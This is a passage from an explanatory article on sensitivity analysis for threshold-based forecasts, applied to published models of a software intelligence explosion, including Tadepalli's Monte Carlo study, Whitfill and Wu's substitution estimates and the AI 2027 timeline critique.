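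Boundary-seeking sampling extends this idea to several inputs. The analyst runs the full model at a modest number of points spread across the input space and fits a surrogate (also called an emulator) to the results. A common choice is a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction and a standard error for any untested set of inputs. The analyst then runs the full model at the point where the surrogate leaves the most uncertainty about which side of the threshold the output is on, refits the surrogate, and repeats.

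The point most likely to be on the wrong side of the threshold is often not the one predicted closest to it, because standard errors differ between points. Suppose the surrogate predicts an output 0.1 above the threshold at one point, with a standard error of 0.05, and 0.5 above it at another, with a standard error of 0.5. The chance of being on the wrong side is 2% at the first point and 16% at the second, so the second should be run next. A common rule is to stop when every candidate's prediction is at least two standard errors from the threshold.

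The procedure can miss a separate region where the conclusion flips if no early run was near it and the surrogate's estimated uncertainty there is too low. The analyst can guard against this by reserving some runs for random points. *REDS* (2019) combines a surrogate with scenario discovery. It fits an intermediate model to the simulation runs and then extracts a box from that model, aiming to find good boxes from fewer runs.

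### Surrogates for outputs that jump

Most surrogates assume that similar inputs give similar outputs. That assumption is reasonable for the number of operations in a training run but wrong for an output that jumps, for example when a company cancels a project because its funding falls below some level.

Suppose a model's output is 1 when an input is 0.4 and 100 when it is 0.6, with a sudden jump somewhere in between. A straight line through these two points crosses 10 at an input of 0.42 and 90 at 0.58. An analyst using this line would conclude that the flip boundary depends on the threshold, although it is in the same place for every threshold between 1 and 100. More flexible smooth surrogates can also overshoot on both sides of the jump and create false crossings. A Gaussian process may fit the jump by modeling the output as erratic everywhere, which makes its predictions uncertain even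 where the output varies smoothly.

Choosing a different output can sometimes remove the jump. In the growth equation for a software intelligence explosion, for example, the blow-up date 1/(ε · g₀) has no finite value once ε falls to 0, but its reciprocal, ε · g₀, passes smoothly through zero. A surrogate fitted to the reciprocal can therefore use draws from both sides of the boundary.

If no such output exists, the analyst can fit a separate surrogate on each side of the jump. This is easy when the model's equations give the jump's location. Otherwise, a tree can divide the input space into regions with a smooth surrogate in each, or a classifier can estimate the probability that a new point belongs to each side. The analyst then places the next run where that probability is closest to 50%. A pure classifier usually needs more runs than a smooth surrogate because it uses only which side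 each run fell on, not how close the run came to the threshold.

### Rankings near a change of regime

Sensitivity indices can mislead when draws fall on both sides of a threshold. In *Comparison of global sensitivity analysis methods for a fire spread model*, Chen and Li (2024) studied a formula for the speed of fires in Australian eucalypt forests. Its four inputs are temperature, humidity, wind speed and fuel age. Wind speed and fuel age affect the predicted fire speed only when the wind is above 5 km/h.

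Chen and Li gave wind speed a standard deviation of 0.5 km/h and varied its mean from 2 to 8 km/h. They compared the total index, Borgonovo's delta, PAWN and mutual information, which measures how much the output's entropy falls once an input is known. All four gave the same ranking when the mean was at least three standard deviations from the change at 5 km/h, but their rankings differed when it was closer. The table shows the scores for a mean of 4.7 km/h.

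| Measure | Wind speed | Humidity | Mean wind speed at which wind overtakes humidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total index | 0.92 | 0.10 | 4.2 km/h |
| Delta | 0.35 | 0.19 | 4.6 km/h |
| Mutual information | 0.61 | 0.80 | 4.8 km/h |
| PAWN | 0.50 | 0.61 | 4.9 km/h |

When wind speed averages 4.7 km/h, about 27% of draws exceed 5 km/h, and these produce a long tail of fast fires that accounts for most of the variance. Fixing the wind at its mean removes the tail and over 90% of the variance. Humidity affects the speed of every fire, so it scores higher on measures that give the tail less weight. Chen and Li conclude that variance-based indices may be unsuitable near a change of regime.

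For a threshold-driven conclusion, however, the correct ranking of inputs depends on the threshold. With average temperature and humidity, the formula gives a speed of about 53 metres per hour in light wind. Whether a fire exceeds 53 metres per hour depends mostly on humidity, but it will almost never exceed 75 unless the wind is above 5 km/h. An index of the indicator can reflect this change because it is calculated for a specific threshold, while an index of the fire's speed gives the same ranking for every threshold. In *A new strategy for sensitivity analysis when modelling extreme events*, Pianosi and Wagener (2014) propose another solution, comparing output distributions only over the range of interest, such as the tail.

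Beer and colleagues found related problems in their model of dryland vegetation, which can end as desert or with plants. They calculated sensitivity indices separately in four regions of the input space. The results were less informative in the region that straddled the boundary between the two states. In a region where every draw ended as desert, the amount of vegetation didn't vary, so its indices were undefined and the researchers reported them as zero. Those zeros don't show whether the same inputs could push the system across the boundary from elsewhere in the input space.

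High sensitivity indices didn't guarantee that the inputs could be estimated either. Where plants survived, rainfall and the plant death rate both strongly affected the outcome, but the team couldn't estimate them together because a change in one could offset a change in the other. The team had more success locating the boundary between the two outcomes. They mapped the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the fit to the data worsens as estimates move away from their best values, for many combinations of rainfall and initial vegetation. It was highest along the boundary, where a tiny change in the inputs switches the outcome.

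### An order of work for ten inputs

An analyst with a ten-input forecast should first look for a smooth quantity behind the yes-or-no answer and solve for any break-even values the equations allow. The analyst should then run perhaps 10,000 draws, recording the smooth output, the answer and any regime that applied. If fewer than a few hundred draws fall on one side, the analyst should use rare-event methods before comparing the two sides. Otherwise, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances take seconds to calculate and show roughly which values of each input favour a pass.

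Before dropping an input with a small distance, the analyst should check its total index. With 1,000 rows, pick-freeze takes 12,000 runs for ten inputs, though complex models can need far more rows. *Tree-based ensemble methods for sensitivity analysis of environmental models* (Jaxa-Rozen and Kwakkel, 2018) showed that Extra-Trees, an algorithm that combines many randomised decision trees, closely approximated the relative sizes of the total indices with less computation. Extra-Trees also accepts inputs that are choices rather than numbers, such as two rival growth equations or definitions of general AI.

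Mapping the boundary is easier once only three or four inputs remain. Logistic regression on the logarithms of the inputs is a good start if the forecast multiplies them, and a decision tree or PRIM is better if the forecast depends on separate conditions. The online guide *Sensitivity Analysis* notes that a tree can reuse the draws from a variance-based analysis, so fitting one may need no new model runs. Boundary-seeking sampling is worthwhile only if the model is slow or the boundary is still unclear.

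The last step is to test the rule on new draws, including some close to the boundary and some with the dropped inputs at extreme values. Using different input distributions will change the share of draws that pass and the coverage and density of any box, but it will not move the flip boundary, which depends only on the model and the threshold.

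## A Monte Carlo study of the software intelligence explosion

Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, applied variance-based sensitivity indices to the disputed question of whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration with no growth in hardware or human researchers. The paper gives its inputs in enough detail for a reader to check the main results by hand and see which assumptions they depend on.

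### Two conditions for an explosion

Most models of this feedback loop measure research effort in a single unit, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore divides AI research into many tasks and tracks two quantities. Capability, α, is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency, ν, is the output AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Both depend on the level of AI technology, A:

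growth rate of A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

ν = c · A^η

1 − α = A^(−μ)

R is research output, δ and c are constants, and λ and β have the same roles as in the earlier growth equation. The exponents η and μ measure how quickly better technology raises efficiency and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. The number of human researchers, L, and the stock of compute, Z, stay fixed.

R can't exceed the total supply of human and AI labour, L + νZ. It also can't exceed L · (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)), however much compute there is, because humans still have to do the tasks AI doesn't do. The parameter σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. If AI does 90% of the tasks (α = 0.9), the second limit is ten times human-only output when σ is 0 and about 370 times when σ is 0.61.

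In the long run, R grows in line with the lower ceiling. Progress accelerates only if that growth outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, which requires both of these:

efficiency returns: r_E = λη / β > 1

capability returns: r_C = λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

If only the first condition holds, the tasks left to humans slow progress on the rest. If only the second holds, the same compute spreads over more tasks and the AI workforce grows too slowly. The lower of the two ratios, which Tadepalli calls the binding returns, sets the long-run pace. When it is 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research raises the growth rate by only about 5%.

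Nobody can observe these exponents directly, because A has no natural unit. But if research input and technology both grow at constant rates over some period, R^λ and A^β must grow equally fast, and the ratios become

r_E = g_ν / g_R

r_C = k · s · g_h / ((1 − σ) · g_R)

where g_ν is the growth rate of efficiency and g_R that of research input. The other terms estimate capability growth from METR's time horizons, because no complete list of AI research tasks exists. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer, and that the share of working hours in tasks longer than T falls in proportion to T^(−k). Each doubling of the horizon then automates the same fraction of the remaining work, 60% when k is 1.31. The horizon grows at rate g_h, and only the share s that comes from software counts, since compute is fixed.

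### Six inputs and 200,000 draws

Growth rates in the table are in log points per year, so 0.69 means doubling every year. A log-uniform distribution gives equal probability to equal percentage changes within its range.

| Input | Baseline | Range | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth, g_ν | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | log-normal |
| Research labour growth, g_R | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | log-uniform |
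| Time-horizon growth, g_h | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | log-normal |
| Software share of horizon growth, s | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | uniform |
| Task-length exponent, k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | log-uniform |
| Substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | uniform |

Tadepalli drew all six independently, 200,000 times, with these results:

| | Baseline | Median | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
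| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Binding returns (the lower of the two) | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions hold in 49% of draws. Only the capability condition holds in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. With this many draws, the sampling error in the 49% figure is only about 0.1 percentage points. However, this figure is not the probability of an explosion. Tadepalli considers the data too noisy to support a precise probability, even for someone who takes the model literally, and the data describe past rather than current AI development.

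The efficiency result is easy to reproduce. The standard deviation is 0.40 for the logarithm of g_ν and 0.17 for the logarithm of g_R, which gives 0.43 for the logarithm of their ratio. The central ratio of 1.07 is 0.07 above the threshold on the logarithmic scale, or 0.16 standard deviations. A normal distribution has 56% of its draws above a threshold that far below its mean.

### Why the baseline says yes and the median says no

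Running the model once at its baseline values gives two ratios above 1, so an analyst who did only that would forecast an explosion. The median binding return is 0.99, which suggests no explosion. This is the same finding as the 49%, since a median falls below 1 exactly when fewer than half the draws exceed 1.

The two answers differ because every draw must pass both tests, so high capability returns can't make up for low efficiency returns, or the reverse. Efficiency returns alone would give an explosion in 56% of draws, but in 7% of draws low capability returns prevent it.

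Capability returns also exceed the threshold by a wider margin at the baseline than in the simulation. The baseline value of k is 1.31, but the median of its distribution is 0.99. For σ, the baseline is 0.61 and the median is 0.42. With every input at its median, capability returns are about 1.9, compared with 3.45 at the baseline.

Changing one input at a time would hide this weakness. From the baseline, lowering k to the bottom of its range leaves capability returns at 1.37, and lowering σ to 0 leaves them at 1.35. No other input, varied alone within its range, brings them below 1. Lowering both k and σ that far brings them to 0.53.

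The estimate of 1.31 for k comes from only 15 tasks, all of which took skilled people more than four hours. The same method gives 0.73 for tasks above two hours and 0.52 for tasks above one hour, although a true power law would give about the same value at every cut-off. Most of the longest tasks also have no measured time, and no measured time exceeds 18.5 hours. Leaving out long tasks makes them look rarer than they are, so 1.31 is probably too high.

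Tadepalli is more confident that efficiency is the bottleneck, because efficiency returns are the lower of the two ratios in 80% of draws. Research labour growth doesn't affect this comparison, since both ratios divide by it. Even if the central efficiency rate were raised from 0.92 to 1.17, the highest of the estimates it is based on, efficiency returns would still be lower in roughly 70% of draws.

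The paper suggests that a policymaker who wants to prevent an explosion could therefore limit efficiency progress. Cutting efficiency returns by about 6% would be enough at the baseline, but the top of the 95% interval would require a 60% cut, so it is clearer what to limit than by how much.

### How much each input matters

An input's first-order index is the expected share of the variance in the answer that learning the input would remove. The index is 0.45 for efficiency growth, 0.11 for research labour growth, 0.02 each for k and σ, 0.01 for the software share and 0.00 for time-horizon growth. Learning all five inputs other than efficiency growth together would remove an expected 0.24 of the variance.

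Two other results follow from these figures, though Tadepalli doesn't report them. Efficiency growth alone accounts for 0.45 of the variance and the other five inputs for 0.24, so the remaining 0.31 comes from interactions between efficiency growth and the others. The total index for efficiency growth is therefore 0.45 + 0.31 = 0.76. Replacing only the efficiency rate in each draw with a new random value would flip the answer in about 38% of draws, compared with 50% when replacing all six inputs.

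The input ranges explain why the interaction is so large. Research labour growth is always between 0.64 and 1.15. If efficiency growth is below 0.64, no draw produces an explosion. If it is above 1.15, the efficiency condition always holds and only capability can prevent an explosion. This matches Tadepalli's finding that an explosion occurs in 0% of draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and 85% of draws with the fastest fifth. In about half of all draws, efficiency growth is between the two limits, and the outcome also depends on research labour growth.

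Measuring efficiency growth perfectly would still leave considerable doubt. On average, the remaining variance would equal that of a forecast of 84% or 16%.

σ accounts for about half the variance in the logarithm of capability returns, more than any other input. It has little influence on the final answer, with an index of 0.02, because capability is rarely what prevents an explosion. Time-horizon growth has little influence for the same reason. Using METR's slower trend since 2019, which reversed the earlier conclusion about a 167-hour horizon, only lowers baseline capability returns from 3.45 to 2.3.

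### When the two conditions depend on each other

If one condition holds in 56% of draws and another holds in 85%, the Fréchet bounds imply that both hold in between 41% and 56% of draws. Even if both shares are exactly right, whether an explosion occurs in most draws can therefore depend entirely on how the two conditions vary together.

Independent conditions would give 48%. The simulation gives 49% because slow growth in research labour raises both returns ratios at once.

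Tadepalli drew the inputs independently because they come from unrelated data sources. That reason is weaker for efficiency growth and the software share of horizon growth, since faster algorithmic progress raises both. One published estimate of training efficiency also appears twice in the paper, as part of the efficiency rate and as a check on the software share. Allowing for the link between these two inputs would push the result towards 56%. A trade-off between them would push it towards 41%, for instance if a company could make its AI systems cheaper only by moving researchers away from new capabilities.

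### Four estimates of efficiency growth

The efficiency rate of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. The first, 1.17, has half the weight. Gundlach and colleagues inferred it from the price of running open-weight AI models that reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. It is the only one of the four based on the cost of running AI models, which determines how many AI researchers a stock of chips can support.

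The other three concern training and each have a sixth of the weight. Two are close to the first, at 0.99 for language models and 0.92 for image recognition. The last, 0.09, comes from another study by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old model designs with and without individual innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023, but all except a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale.

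The next table shows the share of draws that meet the efficiency condition, recalculated under different ways of combining the four estimates. The last column uses the Fréchet bounds to combine that share with the 85% for capability.

| Method | Central rate | Efficiency condition holds | Possible share with an explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli's weighted average | 0.92 | 56% | 41–56% |
| Four separate distributions, sampled by weight | no single value | 57% | 42–57% |
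| Weighted average without 0.09 | 1.08 | 70% | 55–70% |
| Running costs only | 1.17 | 74% | 59–74% |
| Geometric average with the same weights | 0.71 | 33% | 18–33% |
| Geometric average that also weights by precision | 0.54 | 13% | 0–13% |

An explosion occurs in most draws if the analyst leaves out the lowest estimate, but in a minority if the analyst keeps all four and averages their logarithms. Both results hold however the two conditions depend on each other. Reducing the weight of the lowest estimate from 17% to about 15% would raise the share of draws with an explosion to 50%.

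Tadepalli rejects the last method in the table because it depends on how precise each estimate is, and the lowest estimate has no published error range. That objection doesn't apply to the geometric average with fixed weights. Because the geometric average is based on the average of logarithms, it is also a natural choice for the centre of a log-normal distribution, which is symmetric in logarithms.

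The lowest estimate of the efficiency rate, 0.09, pulls down the average of the distribution that Tadepalli chose. Oddly, the simulation then practically never draws a value near 0.09, because it is 5.8 standard deviations below the distribution's centre. Sampling from four separate distributions avoids this. One draw in six then has an efficiency rate near 0.09 and no chance of an explosion, but the others pass more often, so the overall share that passes hardly changes.

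It isn't clear that the lowest estimate deserves less weight. Chan and colleagues point out that past software progress happened while compute was growing fast, and that some innovations, including the transformer design behind today's language models, bring large gains only at large scale. Estimates of returns from that period may therefore be too high for a future with fixed compute. But developers already work at large scale, so new innovations that need it could still bring gains. The relevant rate may be between 0.09 and the other three estimates.

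Price data give much higher figures. The price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Chan and colleagues cite this fall to show how fast an automated workforce might grow, and attribute a substantial part of the fall to software. Tadepalli leaves these figures out because they also reflect cheaper hardware, pricing decisions and extra spending on training to make AI models cheaper to run. If the fall were entirely due to efficiency, even the 9-fold figure would put efficiency returns at about 2.6.

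### What counts as research input

The baseline for research labour growth, 0.86, comes from staff growth at leading AI companies since late 2022. Only one of the four efficiency estimates falls within that period, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and the other three cover roughly the decade before it. Tadepalli acknowledges this mismatch, which matters because a returns ratio should compare progress with the research that produced it.

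The result depends even more on which researchers are counted than on which years are used. Tadepalli mentions that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year, or 0.21 log points. That rate would raise baseline efficiency returns to 4.4, and nearly every draw would produce an explosion. Counting only the companies' researchers is reasonable if the companies make most of the advances themselves, but Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, note that AI companies also build on academic work. They think academic inputs probably grew more slowly, so counting them would raise the estimated returns.

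Counting experiments as an input has the opposite effect. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and spending on it has grown faster than staff numbers. The top of Tadepalli's range, 1.15, corresponds to a weight of about two-thirds on compute spending and one-third on labour. At that rate, baseline efficiency returns fall to 0.80.

This adjustment changes only how fast past inputs appear to have grown. The model includes compute for running AI researchers but not for experiments. Tadepalli calls this omission critical and describes the paper as a theory of what AI labour can contribute. In an actual software explosion, the AI workforce would multiply while the hardware for experiments stayed the same. Ho and Whitfill calculate that a simple allowance for this cuts the returns to a third of their original value, which puts all their central estimates below 1. Researchers dispute how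 far labour can replace experimental compute, and Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, get opposite answers from two versions of their model.

### Other estimates of the returns ratio

Other researchers have estimated a single returns ratio, which corresponds to Tadepalli's efficiency returns. In their Forethought paper on automating AI research, Eth and Davidson found that progress in several areas of software was probably faster than growth in the number of researchers. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Houlden, simulates software progress with a fixed amount of compute for experiments and uses a central value of 1.2 for the ratio. Tadepalli also quotes an estimate from computer chess by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho.

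| Estimate | Based on | Central value | Range | Side of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Both |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | not given | 1–4 | From 1 upwards |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Both |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Both, mostly below |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Above |
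| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Both |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | about 1.2 | 0.38–2.71 | Both |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable, because Ho and Whitfill's are 90% intervals, while Tadepalli's interval and the one for chess are 95% intervals. The interval for language models, the field closest to the question, is entirely above 1, but only just. That estimate uses the number of published papers as its measure of research effort.

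The rows are also not independent evidence, because all the estimates use much the same growth model, and several share data or authors. They also share the inference that if algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown, automating the research will set off an explosion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this inference as conventional, but Ho and Whitfill doubt that it holds so far outside past experience. Economists designed the model for inputs that grow by a few percent a year, and it sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once.

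Chan and colleagues rely on Ho and Whitfill's estimates but list reasons why the true ratio could be higher or lower. For example, most estimates ignore improvements made after the initial training run, and a more capable AI researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. Using the average of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, an r of about 1.39, they calculate that AI progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation.

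That is a stricter definition of an explosion than Tadepalli's, which requires only that progress keep accelerating. If Chan and colleagues' calculation used a ratio of 1.07 with the same β and the same first doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would take about seven years to become ten times as fast. A forecast can therefore meet Tadepalli's definition without meeting one that requires years of progress to happen in months.

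Full automation also changes the condition. If AI could do every research task, humans would no longer be a bottleneck and only efficiency returns would matter. In 56% of Tadepalli's draws, those returns exceed 1, so the majority answer changes from no to yes. This comparison is only suggestive, because the model never reaches full automation and Tadepalli says it is unsuited to studying that case. The model also treats superhuman skill at choosing research directions only as extra efficiency, although other forecasts give that skill a central role.

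Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates about a 50% chance that the software feedback loop alone sustains acceleration. This is a judgement about what would happen after automation, and its closeness to 49% doesn't confirm either figure. The article also estimates about 65% for a feedback loop through better chip technology and 80% for one through chip production.

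### Wider loops and current feedback

Two other papers from 2026 use different thresholds to study related questions. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how better software, research in other sectors and rising economic output can reinforce one another. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. That result crosses the threshold for explosive growth, but it doesn't show that software returns alone exceed 1, because growth elsewhere contributes to it.

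A rough calculation with existing data in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that feedback loops in AI progress are currently too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but are getting stronger. The paper represents AI progress as a network of effects, each with an elasticity that gives the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Whether progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop, so small errors in them can compound. Three elasticities of 1.05 have a product of 1.16, but if each is 10% lower, the product is 0.84.

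This is consistent with the ratios above 1 in the table, because Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of the feedback today, while people still do much of the research, and most of the ratios describe a future in which AI does all of it. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They think the most uncertain part is how much algorithmic progress would speed up as AI systems become more capable.

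The speed of the feedback loop matters as well as its strength. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that capability can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time each cycle takes falls rapidly towards zero. The fixed delay considered earlier rules this out, and Tadepalli's equation omits delays.

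## Published forecasts re-run under other assumptions

All 200,000 of Tadepalli's draws used the same equations, so none of them could show what would happen if an equation were wrong. To find out, an analyst has to change the specification and rerun the forecast. In published AI forecasts, such changes have reversed conclusions that no plausible change to a single input would have reversed.

### Whether AI labour can replace compute

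Whether a growing AI workforce could keep making discoveries with a fixed stock of chips depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (not the σ in Tadepalli's model). If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising firm raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

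Whitfill and Wu combine the inputs in a standard formula for research effort:

F = (γ · K^s + (1 − γ) · L^s)^(1/s), with s = (σ − 1)/σ

K is research compute, L is labour by humans and AI systems, and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ). The table shows how much research effort rises when labour grows and compute stays fixed, for equal weights and equal starting amounts.

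| σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times the effort | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 32 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is below 1, compute sets a ceiling on research effort. Progress can then keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. It would in that case accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, there is no ceiling, and an explosion requires only that the returns ratio r exceed 1. If it is exactly 1, r must exceed 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on compute. This threshold is 2 when compute and labor have equal weights.

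This threshold applies to the long run. If σ is 0.9, an explosion in the strict sense is impossible unless ideas get easier to find, but research effort could still grow several hundredfold before a lack of compute stopped it. A forecast of very fast progress for a few years could therefore be correct even if σ is slightly below 1.

### Two answers from the same 27 observations

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. There are 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. If companies choose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute, then

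ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/p)

where H is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. The slope of a line fitted to the data is the estimate of σ. It came out at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so the two inputs look like strong substitutes.

The second specification assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. As those models grow, the same amount of compute allows fewer such experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced research compute in the formula with research compute divided by training compute, which represents the number of near-frontier experiments researchers could run. This adds one control variable to the regression, the logarithm of training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable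 from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Price trends explain the difference. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies shifted their spending towards it, as they would if compute could replace staff. But frontier models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, companies shifted their spending towards the input that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't replace it with staff.

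The data can't show which specification is right. If the first were correct, adding training compute should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. The second depends on the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio varied. The second specification explains 98% of the variance, compared with 86% for the first, but this is weak evidence in its favour because research compute is always set to a third of training compute, which puts nearly the same variable on both sides of the equation.

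Whitfill and Wu also re-ran both specifications with different samples and methods. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Version | σ with compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
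| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but this is true only of the second column of estimates. In the first, a different way of calculating compute prices lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, about one standard error below the threshold of 1, so the first specification doesn't reliably support substitution either. The estimate from 2020 onwards is above 1, but by less than one standard error.

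Averaging the two main estimates would not settle the question, because one describes replacing compute and the other describes replacing experiments. Their simple average is 1.24, which suggests that an explosion is possible, but neither specification supports a value near 1.24. A weighted average exceeds 1 whenever the first estimate gets more than 41% of the weight, so the conclusion would depend on the choice of weights.

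A better approach is to run the forecast under each specification and weight the results by how likely each specification is. Suppose r has a 56% chance of exceeding 1, which is the share of Tadepalli's draws with efficiency returns above 1, and suppose ideas never get easier to find. The probability of an explosion is then 56% if σ is above 1 and zero if it is below. Someone would therefore have to be more than 89% confident that σ is above 1 to think an explosion more likely than not.

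Both specifications also assume that AI systems will be no better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. If AI systems were better at this, the same compute would provide more useful experiments, and the ceiling in the second specification would rise.

### A forecast that hardly depends on its threshold

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Alongside it, the group published a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. The group and its critics have since re-run this forecast several times.

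The simpler version of the model extrapolates METR's time horizons at an 80% success rate. It starts from a 15-minute horizon that doubles in 4.5 months and ends when the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. One forecaster, Eli Lifland, set that threshold at 10 years of work, and a colleague set it at 1.5 months. The model gives about 45% weight to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and about the same to growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

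The computational physicist who writes as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out what the second curve implies. If the first doubling takes T₀ months, the next takes 0.9 · T₀, the one after that 0.81 · T₀, and so on. The time for n doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

T₀ · (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9^n approaches zero, so infinitely many doublings take a total of T₀/0.1. If T₀ is 4.5 months, the total is 45 months, and the horizon becomes infinite around January 2029. Neither the starting horizon nor the threshold affects this date. The curve follows the same law as the earlier equation for hyperbolic growth, with an ε of about 0.15.

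With 167 working hours in a month, the 1.5-month threshold is 10 doublings above 15 minutes, and the 10-year threshold is 16.3 doublings above it. The table gives the months needed to reach each threshold, not counting any speed-up from AI systems helping with research.

| Reduction in time per doubling | Threshold of 1.5 months | Threshold of 10 years | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (exponential) | 45 | 73 | never |
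| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 8% | 32 | 42 | 56 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

Raising the threshold from 1.5 months to 10 years delays the superhuman coder by 28 months under exponential growth, but by only 8 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Under the second assumption, the forecasters' 80-fold disagreement about how capable the system had to be made little difference to the date. The choice of curve mattered far more, since assuming exponential growth instead delays arrival at the 10-year threshold by three years.

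One reader lowered the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation. The most likely arrival date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

The original simulation drew the doubling time and the threshold at random but fixed the reduction at exactly 10% and the starting horizon at exactly 15 minutes. A sensitivity index calculated from its draws would have been zero for the reduction only because the reduction never varied. An update in May 2025 treated the reduction as uncertain.

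Past data can't determine which curve to use. titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points. The fits were almost equally good, but the shrinking-doubling curve, with a fitted reduction of 8.4%, gives an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gives a horizon of a few months.

### The reply, and a corrected error

In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, AI Futures Project accepts the arithmetic but rejects the nanosecond test. It argues that the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable AI systems already are, so if the present horizon were shorter, the present doubling time would have to be longer and the whole curve should move to the right.

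This considerably changes the sensitivity to the starting value. Suppose the true starting horizon is 7.5 minutes instead of 15. If the first doubling still takes 4.5 months, the forecast reaches a 10-year horizon less than a month later. If the curve moves to the right instead, the extra doubling takes 5 months and delays the 10-year horizon by the same amount. Both calculations are correct, but the first fixes the length of the first doubling, while the second fixes the doubling time at each horizon. The reply doesn't make the model more sensitive to its threshold, because a higher threshold adds doublings at the end of the curve, where they are shortest.

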